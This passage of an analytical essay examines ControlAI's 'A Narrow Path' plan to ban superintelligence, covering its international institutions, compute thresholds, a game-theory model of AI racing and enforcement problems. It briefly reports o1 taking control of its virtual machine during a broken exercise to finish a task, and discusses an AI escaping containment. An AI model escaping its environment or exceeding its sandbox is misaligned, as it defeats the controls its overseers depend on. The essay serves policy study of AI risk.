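# A Narrow Path, Phases 1 and 2: the proposed international AI institutions and the later development of transformative AI

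## What A Narrow Path proposes and why it has three phases

*A Narrow Path* is a policy plan for preventing superintelligent AI from causing human extinction. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns among lawmakers, published it in October 2024. Andrea Miotti, who founded and directs ControlAI, wrote it with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. The plan has three phases, numbered from zero. Phase 0, Safety, would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. Phase 1, Stability, would add international institutions to keep that prohibition in force: a treaty commission, a joint research unit (GUARD) and a tribunal. Phase 2, Flourishing, would develop the science for building very powerful AI that stays under human control.

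ControlAI announced *A Narrow Path* in a newsletter post of 2 October 2024. One later paper dates the plan to April 2024, but that looks too early, as people who discussed it that autumn also treated it as new. Wood (2024), in *The Narrow Path*, a set of questions and answers following a November webinar, lists it among "recently published documents" and names Miotti as lead author. Miotti explained the reasoning at length in Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast interview from late October 2024. The host was sympathetic but pressed him on several weak points.

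### The premise

The whole plan depends on the claim that nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people. Miotti's reasons are mostly about what developers don't know. Engineers create a modern language model by running a mathematical search over billions of numerical settings and keeping what works, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and they may still be discovering its abilities a year after release. The usual method for making such a model behave, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that people rate highly. Miotti compares it to training an animal one doesn't understand with candy and a stick, because it shapes the behaviour the trainer sees but reveals little about what the system would do in other situations. Scaling laws, the observed regularities that link more computing power to better models, predict that a larger model will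 be better, but not the point at which it will, say, become good at persuading people.

Miotti then goes further and calls extinction the default outcome of building superintelligence now. He doesn't argue for this at length in the interview, relying instead on warnings from Nobel laureates, company heads and the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak. The plan doesn't need so strong a claim. A substantial chance that uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone is enough to motivate a ban, because there would be no second attempt. Miotti expects superintelligence to arrive three to fifteen years from 2024. The low end comes from a forecast by OpenAI's Sam Altman, and the high end applies if scaling yields less than expected but algorithms keep improving. He thinks the exact figure matters little, because governments would struggle to meet either deadline.

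The plan's introduction made its case rather carelessly. Soon after the launch, a reader on a forum where ControlAI had announced the plan checked four of the introduction's claims against their footnotes and judged about half of them sound. The claim that people can create AI to rival humanity rested on a 2023 magazine article whose author had given ChatGPT an IQ test and put its score at 155. The reader thought the claim was probably true but the source was useless as support. An appeal to "reasonable" estimates had no source. The reader accepted the two footnotes for the claim that companies speak of "when" superintelligence will exist and not "if", but another commenter rejected them because one was an essay that an Anthropic employee had written in a personal capacity and both were heavily hedged. The evidence that political leaders acknowledge the risk held up better.

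One reply pointed out that a writer can leave out a reference and still be trying to describe the world accurately. ControlAI answered other comments in the thread but not this one. The complaint is fair but limited. The critic agreed with much of the piece and rated it no worse than other writing in the AI policy debate, and the doubtful footnotes concern how near superintelligence is and who expects it, not whether anyone could control it. A writer today could easily find a better source for the first claim.

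### Superintelligence, transformative AI and compute thresholds

Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. In 2024, ControlAI's Miotti described it as AI smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, and in many cases smarter than all humans combined. In 2026, *Superintelligent AI*, on the group's website, defined it as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Defining it by power instead of ability probably appeals more to defence ministers, but it gives regulators less to test before a system is running.

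Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the economy and society profoundly, and under the plan people would build it only if it stays under human control. Miotti imagines something like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, extended to most of chemistry and biology. Such a system would far outperform any human in its field without being an agent with plans of its own. He also expects transformative AI to automate whatever labour people choose to hand over. Yet he told the Future of Life Institute that an AI as generally competent as a human is already in "danger territory", because it could do AI research and so speed up the development of its successors. The AI that the plan permits must therefore be able to automate large parts of the economy while remaining less generally capable than a human worker, and nobody can yet measure where that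 limit lies.

In the meantime the plan uses a stand-in, the compute threshold. This is a legal limit on the amount of calculation that goes into training a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of adjustable settings in the model and D the number of word fragments in its training data. A model with 70 billion settings and 15 trillion word fragments therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A law can name a figure of that kind and attach duties to anything above it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which sets out a different treaty, would require audits of the model, of the developer's information security and of its governance once training passes the threshold.

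Miotti concedes that compute is only a proxy for capability. The "Chinchilla" scaling results showed developers how to split the same compute budget better between model size and training data, and models improved a great deal without using more compute. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did much of its extra computation while answering questions, which a limit on training compute doesn't count. As a backstop, the plan's licensing rules would treat an AI that outperforms human remote workers on their own tasks as having crossed the threshold, regardless of how much compute it used.

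### Phase 0 in outline

The twenty years in Phase 0 are a design target that isn't based on an estimate of when researchers will solve control. Miotti calls the number a "forcing function" because it made the authors ask whether their measures, taken together, would hold for that long, when policy writers usually ask only whether a measure would help a little. He also thinks new institutions and new science need about that much time, allowing for the usual delays, and says that some people who know how governments work find it too short.

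A Narrow Path relies on several main rules. The first forbids AIs from improving other AIs, since a system that can upgrade itself can outgrow every other limit. Miotti's example of a clear violation is GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5, and he admitted in 2024 that companies were already using their models to speed up their own engineers. To spare ordinary software, A Narrow Path restricts the rule to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by programmers. An early forum commenter replied that this definition includes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI, so the rule remains onerous. That seems right, since the definition protects handwritten code, which few people were worried about. It also leaves the courts to decide the hard question of how much help is too much.

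The second rule forbids systems that can break out of their environment. The reason is much the same, since confining a system is pointless if it can get out. Miotti again used o1 as the example. During a security exercise that happened to be broken, the model gained control of the virtual machine around it and started a new environment in which it could finish the task.

A third rule requires AI to be bounded, so that a developer can state before deployment what a system will be unable to do. This is easy for a program that reads cancer scans. The developer of a general system might, for instance, prove that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not derived any on its own. Miotti thinks general systems can be bounded in principle but says nobody has done it. National regulators would license advanced development and check all these conditions, with the burden of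 proof on the company.

### Why a ban needs two more phases

If several countries pass these laws, each will be at a disadvantage to rivals that haven't, and Miotti expects their governments to start asking why they should hold back while others rush ahead. A few determined holdouts would be enough to undo the ban, because superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone. Even if one company learned to control its systems, nothing would oblige a competitor abroad to use the same method. Phase 1 is meant to address this problem. According to the launch summary, its purpose is to keep the controls from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry or rogue development by states and other groups.

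The interviewer raised the worry that a body able to stop everyone on Earth from building something is itself dangerous. Miotti answered that people already live under such rules for nuclear and biological weapons and are glad of them. His better argument is that the further dangerous AI spreads, the more surveillance it will take to contain it, so anyone who fears an intrusive regime has a reason to want controls early, while they can still concentrate on a few large data centres. This is a good argument against delay, but it does little to reassure someone who doubts that the controls would stay confined to data centres, particularly if algorithms keep making smaller amounts of compute more useful.

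Miotti insists that narrower AI would still bring enormous change without superintelligence, so the Phase 0 ban is not a ban on progress. But it does rule out the most capable systems, and with them much of what A Narrow Path hopes for, including the end of disease and extreme poverty. Phase 2 is meant to work out how people could build such systems safely. It would also strengthen the ban. Compute thresholds don't measure intelligence directly and become less accurate as algorithms improve, so the ban weakens the longer it relies on them. With a real measurement of intelligence, regulators could find the level at which AI becomes uncontrollable and set the legal limit a safety margin below it, as bridge engineers do. The same science would supply the bounds that Phase 0 demands and that developers of general systems can't yet provide.

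The order of the phases is less clear than their numbering suggests. In the launch summary, Phase 0 should prevent superintelligence for twenty years, Phase 1 should produce an oversight system that does not collapse over time, and Phase 2 begins with rogue development prevented and a stable international system in place. Neither the summary nor Miotti's interview includes a test for when these goals have been met or identifies who would decide. Taken literally, the first goal could be confirmed only after twenty years, and "does not collapse over time" could never be confirmed. Miotti evidently doesn't mean the goals literally, since he says that governments could put the safety rules in place, coordinate globally and lay the scientific foundations in under twenty years. On his account, the work of all three phases happens within the twenty years.

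Others found this unclear too. At the webinar that Wood chaired, one questioner took Phase 1 to be the stage that lasts twenty years. Another worried that if the phases ran strictly in sequence, one or two states or individuals could entrench themselves in power before Phase 1 began. Robert Whitfield, a panelist who chairs the trustees of the One World Trust, answered that he was not sure the plan ruled out overlap. He thought work on Phase 1 could certainly begin early, but the pause had to come first. Some overlap seems unavoidable, because Phase 0 already relies on an international agreement for part of its enforcement, and GUARD, a Phase 1 body, would be developing advanced AI before Phase 2 formally began.

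### What ControlAI has promoted since

ControlAI has run a different campaign since March 2025. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which sets out the campaign, describes *A Narrow Path* as groundwork and keeps most of Phase 0: a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, prohibitions on precursors such as automated AI research and hacking, proof before a system runs that it will not use forbidden capabilities, and licences for advanced development. Countries would first pass these laws at home, then build pressure for a treaty. ControlAI's companion essay, *Designing the DIP*, says the campaign "applies the principles" of the earlier plan. It defines success as national bans plus an international agreement to enforce them, and says this would solve the whole problem of superintelligence development, without mentioning Phase 2.

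By 2026 the message had narrowed further. In a March report on its results, ControlAI (2026) calls for national prohibitions and for international agreements modelled on those against nuclear proliferation, backed by inspections and sanctions. The report does not mention *A Narrow Path*, a joint laboratory or transformative AI. The Canadian campaign statement in AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* asks Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime, a phrase Miotti had used for Phase 1 in 2024. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that bills in the United States and Britain sought to ban superintelligent AI. Two weeks later, in September, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

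ControlAI still promotes Phase 0 and the enforcement half of Phase 1 in general terms. Its public case no longer includes GUARD or Phase 2, though it hasn't disowned them. This may only be a matter of timing, since a group with fewer than fifteen staff that is trying to win a first national ban has little reason to lobby for a research programme that comes later. But it gives governments one fewer reason to join. In 2024 Miotti appealed to hesitant countries with both the common danger and a share in whatever GUARD produced, while ControlAI's 2026 report relies only on the danger.

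## The treaty, the commission, GUARD and the tribunal

Phase 1 would put the national bans of Phase 0 under an international treaty and create three bodies. The International AI Safety Commission would oversee AI development across the member states. GUARD would do advanced AI research for all of them, and an international AI tribunal would act as the court. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the system has to be "beneficial for all participants" as well as stable.

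Miotti, Kasten and Bilge posted a summary of *A Narrow Path* on a forum on 7 October 2024. It describes Phase 1 in two sentences, both about its purpose, and refers readers to the full plan for details. It doesn't cover who could join, how the commission would vote, who would pay for GUARD or who would appoint the tribunal's judges.

Members' basic obligation is fairly clear. They would keep the Phase 0 controls in force at home and accept international oversight. National regulators would presumably still do most of the daily work. The plan gives them power to stop a training run, revoke a licence, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. Few governments would hand such powers to an international body, so the commission would probably spend much of its time checking that the regulators use them.

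Keeping the laboratory, the overseer and the court separate is sensible. If only GUARD may do certain research, it has an interest in finding that others are breaking the rules, so it shouldn't judge whether they are. How separate the bodies would be in practice depends on who appoints their leaders.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, divides the work more finely. Published in 2024 by CIGI, a Canadian think tank, it suggests a council for the main political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a joint laboratory, and an adjudication mechanism for disputes. Its commission would only advise, while the commission in *A Narrow Path* would be the overseer. Unless Phase 1 gives some of these jobs to other bodies, the *Narrow Path* commission would have to negotiate the rules, supply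 the science behind them and inspect for breaches. Combining these jobs might be quicker, but it would make it easy for governments to pressure the scientists.

### MAGIC and the compute-cap treaty

Miotti had proposed a joint laboratory a year earlier, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). The paper described a single, highly secure institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that can do most of what people can do. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would check one another's enforcement. To make the ban last, they would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The argument for such strict controls is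 that an AI's abilities may grow quickly during training, so testing only finished models may be too late.

MAGIC's researchers would first try to build models that they could prove safe and that were about as capable as GPT-4, which was among the largest models at the time. They would then move slowly to stronger systems. If they couldn't prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools and discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share with each additional member. General-purpose systems able to automate much of the economy would come later.

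Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, presented MAGIC and a global cap on computing power as parts of one package. They then drafted a treaty for the cap, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Its definition of "dangerous" AI covers human-level systems as well as superintelligence, along with anything else that poses a severe risk to global or national security. The draft defines FLOP as single-precision (32-bit) operations. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or shorter numbers, so a company's lawyers could argue that those operations don't count towards the cap.

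Phase 1 keeps MAGIC's joint laboratory, use of compute limits and promise of shared benefits. The biggest change is that Phase 1 adds a standing commission and a court for policing, which MAGIC would have left mainly to its members watching one another. MAGIC also needed an immediate worldwide moratorium to protect its monopoly, and Hausenloy and colleagues openly set aside whether governments would accept one and what laws would enforce it. In *A Narrow Path*, national licensing puts the ban in place first, and GUARD then joins the existing system. Its goal is also more modest. Phase 2 stops at transformative AI, while MAGIC would go on to stronger models as long as it could prove them safe.

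### Setting and changing the thresholds

*A Narrow Path* still uses compute as its main measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* favors compute over parameter count because regulators can monitor it more easily, and leaves measures of training data to future work. The launch summary gives no figure for the threshold at which research would pass to GUARD. A commenter on the launch post took the core idea to be a Manhattan Project for intelligence with "a ban on competitors", which implies that such a threshold exists.

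Before A Narrow Path, its writers had suggested very different limits. Bilge had drafted a treaty that set two. Only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could go above the lower limit, and even the laboratory couldn't exceed the higher one. The times below assume 1,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice.

| Limit (FLOP) | Where it comes from | Time for 1,000 chips to reach it |
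|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil's compute cap | 42 minutes |
| 10²³ | Bilge's treaty: joint laboratory only above this | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ | MAGIC: joint laboratory only above this | 29 days |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Bilge's treaty: nobody above this | 2 years |

At the lowest limit, a single server with eight chips could finish a forbidden run in under four days. Inspectors who watch large data centres would never notice it, so governments would have to track individual chips or search ordinary offices. Miotti hopes early action will avoid such an intrusive regime.

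Any fixed limit also gets weaker as algorithms improve. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, and other researchers cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. To keep excluding the same systems, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 10²¹ after ten years and about 10¹⁸ after the full twenty, an amount of computation that eight chips can do in five minutes. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower MAGIC's threshold over time because of such improvements, and they concede that compute limits may stop working if advanced models become small and cheap.

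The rule for changing the threshold therefore matters more than the starting number. If every member had to agree to a cut, one government with an ambitious AI company could block it, and the ban would weaken each year without a vote. If a majority could impose a cut, some states would stay out rather than commit to limits they can't foresee.

CIGI's proposal avoids the problem by using levels of risk instead of a number. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and higher-risk AI would need a licence. Only the joint laboratory could build very high-risk systems, and nobody could build the most dangerous ones until adequate safety measures existed. These categories wouldn't go out of date, but applying them would require judging a system's risk before it is built, which nobody can yet do reliably.

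### A suspected training run

Suppose treaty members suspect that one government's defence ministry is training a model without a licence. The run needs 10²⁴ FLOP and the ministry has 1,000 chips, so the run will finish in about a month.

If the ministry rents its chips, the cloud company will probably notice first. The plan would require cloud providers to identify their customers and report to the regulator, and Hausenloy and colleagues pointed out that these companies already track the size of training runs for business reasons. But a ministry that wanted to avoid detection would use its own data centre. The warning might then have to come from monitoring features built into the chips (which the plan calls hardware-enabled mechanisms), a foreign intelligence service or an insider. The launch summary doesn't identify who would receive such a warning.

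Someone then has to inspect the site. The commission is the obvious candidate, but the summary also doesn't cover whether its inspectors could enter a military site without the host's consent. The national regulator might be able to enter under its own law, but it would be investigating its own government, and its formal independence might not help much.

Meanwhile the run continues. The plan relies on the compute provider or the developer to shut a model down in an emergency. A commenter on the launch post thought they might be slow to do so because it would cost them a great deal, and suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue if the regulator used it needlessly. The commenter added that hardware-enabled mechanisms were probably meant to do this eventually. This would be an improvement where the provider and developer are private companies. In the ministry's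 case, however, the provider, the developer and the regulator all belong to the same state. A switch controlled by the commission would work better, but few defence ministries would agree to install one.

The tribunal would presumably decide whether the ministry had broken the treaty. The summary doesn't settle whether the commission could bring the case itself or would have to wait for a member to complain, or whether the accused government could refuse to appear. Speed would be the main difficulty. International courts often take years to reach a judgment, so the tribunal would need a power to order a halt before hearing the whole case. The International Court of Justice used such a power in March 2022 to order Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, and Russia ignored the order.

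A national regulator could enforce the rules against a company, but the summary names no penalty for a government. Under MAGIC, members would cut the offender off from advanced chips, their designs and the machines that make them. This would hurt a country that imports its chips, but perhaps not for months or years, and the 1,000 chips already in the ministry's data centre would keep working. Stopping a training run that takes a month would therefore depend almost entirely on detecting it and on somebody being able to switch off the hardware. The tribunal would be more useful afterwards, when members have to agree on who was at fault and what to do about the finished model.

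### The case for and against one laboratory

A joint laboratory could remove the pressure to race. Its researchers would have no rival to beat, so they could work slowly or stop. It would also give smaller countries a say in a technology that a few American and Chinese companies now control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) adds the historical argument that governments were far more involved in developing nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications than they have been in developing AI.

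In *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, a post from November 2024, Wood also argued that a ban may not last, because better hardware and software will eventually put superintelligence within reach of many groups. This is a serious worry for any ban that might have to last decades, such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). If a rogue group is bound to build superintelligence eventually, it would be better for a carefully chosen team to build it first, with the world's leading safety researchers watching.

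Wood doesn't accept this argument himself. He argues that a careful team can still lose control of what it builds, and that a ban could last longer than its critics expect if narrow AI improves monitoring and people come to see how dangerous the alternative is. He would start with a pause like Phase 0 and move to a single builder only if the science of predicting AI abilities goes well. That seems the right order. GUARD isn't quite the single builder he has in mind, since *A Narrow Path* aims at transformative AI and not superintelligence. But if GUARD is allowed to exceed the limits that bind everyone else, it will be building systems whose behavior nobody can yet predict, and an international charter doesn't make those systems easier to control.

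Physical security helps only up to a point. MAGIC would keep its sensitive computers off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups, monitor their private lives and threaten them with prison if they talked. In support, Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which they say the American military kept secret from 1942 to 1946 with as many as 130,000 people working on it. This is a poor example, because Klaus Fuchs and other spies inside the project passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union while the work was going on. When an audience member at the November webinar asked about doing AI experiments in secure facilities, Wood replied that he would forbid some experiments altogether, because supposedly secure biological laboratories have a long history of leaks and a powerful enough AI might find physical or psychological ways out.

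The better reply is MAGIC's working method, which is to match existing abilities safely before trying anything stronger, and to stop if there is no proof of safety. If the researchers followed it strictly, the laboratory would be much safer than a company. It might also produce very little, because nobody knows how to prove that a general system is safe. Member states that had given up their own AI projects in return for a share of the results would then become impatient and put pressure on the laboratory, even though it had no competitors.

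Even safety research could do harm. One way to make AI easier to understand is to get the same performance from a smaller opaque model. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if such a technique leaked, others could use it to make the largest models far more powerful. They would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. Vetting is prudent, but it makes it harder to promise members an equal share of the laboratory's findings.

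A monopoly would also give power to whoever runs it. In *The Oligarch Control Problem*, from December 2025, Wood warned that the few people who control near-AGI systems could become as hard to restrain as the systems themselves. He blames their incentives more than their characters and doubts that a good record before gaining power guarantees good conduct afterwards. He was writing about the owners of AI systems, but the directors of a successful GUARD would be in a similar position. Miotti uses a comparison with nuclear weapons to defend stopping everyone else, but it doesn't address who would restrain the one body allowed to continue.

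The MAGIC paper comes closer to an answer. Every country could join, and the institution's rules would include benefit-sharing. The paper also considers replacing the single site with a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. It favors this mainly because a variety of approaches would probably speed up safety research, and the network would also spread power. The paper acknowledges that this would make security and control harder. It expects many states to take part in the moratorium but few in the most advanced research. Members outside that research would have to trust those few, and the benefits they received wouldn't give them any control.

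How bad this is depends on the alternative. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares an international project with one run by the United States alone and finds that sharing control would limit any single country's power and lower the risk of a dictatorship built on AI. The case for GUARD is strong if the alternative is a US-only project, but weaker if it is an effective ban that exempts no laboratory.

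*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes a later design that builds on MAGIC and would let member states check the central body directly. An international organisation would hold most of the world's most advanced computing power in a few secure facilities, and states could stop dangerous work with a shared off-switch or, in extreme cases, by intervening on their own. This would make it harder for the organisation to dominate its members, but it would also give powerful countries a constant reason to threaten the facilities, and a false alarm could start a conflict.

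Funding GUARD raises the same problem of control. A commenter on the launch post suggested that GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions to its AI systems. The commenter thought that AI firms might then accept the plan more readily, and that GUARD would be more productive and the dangerous period of racing shorter. ControlAI did not reply. Such sales would give companies something in return for the work they'd have to give up, but shareholders expect growth and subscribers expect regular new models. GUARD would be under the commercial pressure it is meant to escape, and states would find it hard to promise equal benefits while investors held a claim on the profits. Selling access without selling shares would be less risky. MAGIC's designers had considered a "compute bank", through which outside researchers could use the institution's computing power remotely while its staff monitored their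 work. GUARD could charge for a similar service without being obliged to release new models.

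## Whether states would join the treaty and keep to it

Every government would gain if the others stopped building powerful AI and it alone carried on. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a ban by the United States alone would hand "an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to the more than $53 billion that Alibaba was putting into its own effort. *A Narrow Path* proposes a joint ban, but members would still be tempted to break it after signing, because one that secretly carried on while the rest complied would face less competition than before.

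### The moratorium as a game

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out when that temptation wins. Two of them work for the organisation behind the 2025 call for a ban, though anyone can check the algebra. Their model has two states, each of which either races or pauses, and five quantities:

- Δ is the leader's head start in capability, with zero meaning parity.
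- σ is the uncertainty about what building superintelligence will take. The larger it is, the less a head start counts.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- C is the cost to both states of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.
- s is the chance that the winner keeps control of what it builds: 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

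A safe winner scores 1 and a safe loser 1 − W. If the winner loses control, both score −C. Racing also makes a state faster, adding 1 − s, or 0.15, to its capability. Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. If its rival pauses, the state does at least as well by pausing too when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × (1 − P) − 1

If its rival races, the state should pause only when

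C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (eᴮ − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

Take two equal rivals (Δ = 0, so P = 0.5) in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with σ = 0.1. B is then 1.5, and racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. A mutual pause becomes stable once C reaches 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.59. Pausing while the other side races makes sense only from about 8.86. The formula gives these payoffs for three values of C:

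| A state's choice and its rival's | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 0.28 instead of the 0.50 it would get if both paused. Critics of a ban have this case in mind. When C is 3, each state does best by copying the other, and both prefer a joint pause to a race. A treaty could then hold if each state could see that the other had paused, which makes the commission's inspections essential. When C is 10, a state does better by pausing even if its rival races.

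If one state leads by 0.2 and C is 3, the leader should pause in any case, but the laggard should race, because the leader's pause gives it a real chance of overtaking. The laggard would stop racing only once C passed about 3.6. Sharing the winnings so that W falls from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for equal rivals from 1.59 to 0.81, which is a good argument for promising members a share of GUARD's results.

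Most people would probably say that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as geopolitical supremacy is good. On these numbers, every government should already have stopped racing, whatever its rivals were doing. They probably haven't because they don't believe the risk of catastrophe is 15%, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The model represents such governments poorly because it ties speed to danger, so a race with little risk also adds little speed. If racing still added 0.15 to capability but carried only a 1% risk, a mutual pause between equal rivals would be stable only if C were at least about 38.

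The result also assumes that both governments consider catastrophe equally bad. Roussel and colleagues accept that states act on perceptions, but leave differing beliefs to later work. They argue that fear is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the government safety institutes that followed. But official concern can also fall. Their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which the Trump administration has since rescinded, as Opinio Juris' *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) recounts.

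The model also differs from the treaty in assuming that somebody still builds superintelligence after a mutual pause, but safely, which is why equal rivals can expect 0.50 each. Under the plan, nobody would build it for twenty years. A state confident of winning would consider that a worse deal, while one that feared losing might prefer it.

### The view from China

In June 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research hosted a sprint in which participants looked for weaknesses in the plan. A reviewer praised one participant's project, *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems*, for pointing out that Phase 0 lacked incentives for states to join. Another participant's study, which deals mainly with Phase 0, considered China's political economy and identified four ways the treaty could fail there.

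The author first criticises the plan's reliance on an independent national regulator. In China the central government, local governments and favoured companies can all put pressure on regulators, and the author cites failed attempts to regulate the power sector independently in the early 2000s. Small concessions, such as an under-reported training run, might add up until a laboratory was well on its way to superintelligence. The author would ask that regulators be competent and open to inspection rather than independent. The precedent is China's civil nuclear industry, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work alongside Chinese bodies within Party-led ministries.

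This advice is sensible, but the precedent is narrower than it appears. China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so the IAEA inspects only civilian sites that China has offered. An AI treaty would need access to the sites governments least want inspected.

Even if Beijing wanted to keep to the treaty, it would depend on local officials to enforce it, and it rewards those officials for growth and investment. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. They changed only when Beijing bypassed them by sending its own inspection teams. Local governments could protect AI companies in the same way, since provinces such as Anhui and Guizhou already back local AI firms and cloud-computing centres. One proposal is for international bodies to offer equipment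 and training, partly as a polite way to watch local officials, and for Beijing to take more direct control. The clean-air campaign is much better evidence for central inspections than for training.

Laboratories might also cheat without official help. One could train several models below the compute threshold on grey-market chips, pass an audit and then merge them into a much stronger one. The author doubts that anyone inside the company would object, and points to Pinduoduo, a retailer whose apps exploited flaws in Android to collect users' data and interfere with rivals. A treaty could count the compute behind every component of a finished model, but inspectors would still have to find the unregistered chips. The author proposes chips that record training and greater use of the Party committees already inside technology firms. But those committees answer to the Party, so they would enforce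 the treaty only while the Party wanted them to.

The fourth danger is that the Chinese Communist Party stops wanting the treaty. China can't yet make leading chips at scale, so it has a reason to keep its access to foreign markets. As its own industry improves, it will have less to lose by leaving the treaty. The same reasoning applies to the United States, which is already less dependent. The author criticizes the plan for addressing defection by states only in Phase 1, after the treaty system is in place. The author would have the plan offer inducements from the start: market access, advanced chips with built-in monitoring, senior roles in joint projects, and an early promise to share the profits of transformative AI. States that stayed out or left would face sanctions.

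The criticism about timing is the most important. In the middle column of the table, a state stops only if it expects its rival to stop too, so it needs that assurance before its own ban begins. The other three dangers aren't unique to China. American states also compete for data centres, and the author thinks the United States and its AI companies may now be the bigger obstacle.

### Why a compute threshold may not be enough

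Even states that join and intend to comply need a rule that inspectors can check, and a compute threshold becomes less useful every year. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

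The MIRI team cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. The two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart, so progress at that rate would cross the gap in

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

After that, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP now would need less than 10²², and people could train it without telling anyone. The draft also forbids clusters of more than 16 H100-class chips outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s would take almost five years to perform 10²⁴ operations but 18 days for 10²².

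Lowering the thresholds would help for a while, and the draft lets a technical body change them immediately, though the governing council can object. But the limit would eventually be low enough to cover ordinary home computers, which governments may be unable to monitor and, in the team's view, shouldn't monitor. Progress can also be sudden. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress. A completely different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

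For these reasons the team would restrict research as well as training. Members would outlaw work that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. The team admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but thinks verification is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

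That last assumption is quickly becoming outdated. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. A secret programme that relied mostly on these agents would have few scientists for inspectors to interview, so inspectors would have to find it through the chips it ran on.

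ControlAI's plan has no clear equivalent. It forbids AIs from improving other AIs, which would slow algorithmic progress, but Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that he wanted to leave people free to improve AI themselves. Human researchers made most of the past gains, so much of that progress would presumably continue. The plan's comparison with remote workers would reveal an unexpectedly capable model only after somebody had trained it. The MIRI team wants to prevent such models from being trained, because once one exists, governments must control its use as well as further training.

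Miotti's other defence is a cap on the total computing power of each data centre. Inspectors could then calculate a "breakout time", a term from nuclear arms control for how long a cheat would need to finish a forbidden project. He expects this to be years, because the cheat would first have to smuggle in more chips. Algorithmic progress also shortens the breakout time. If the computing power needed to train a given model fell to a third each year, a forbidden model that would take a data centre three years to train would take it only four months two years later.

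A commenter on the *A Narrow Path* launch post called algorithmic progress the plan's main weakness, because governments can't easily block it by monitoring large data centres. The criticism seems right. A ban on algorithmic research would be intrusive and might fail, but without one the plan's compute thresholds are unlikely to last twenty years.

### States that stay outside

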